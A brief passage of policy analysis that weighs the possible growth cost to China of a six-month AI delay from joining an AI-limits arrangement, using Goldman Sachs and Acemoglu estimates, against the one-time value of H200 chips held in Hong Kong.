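Limits on AI development could cost China far more than turning away H200s has. If membership delayed its AI by six months, China would lose about $150 billion a year using Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's effect on growth, or $7 billion a year using Acemoglu's. The H200s in Hong Kong would give China a one-time benefit of at most about $22 billion beyond their price.
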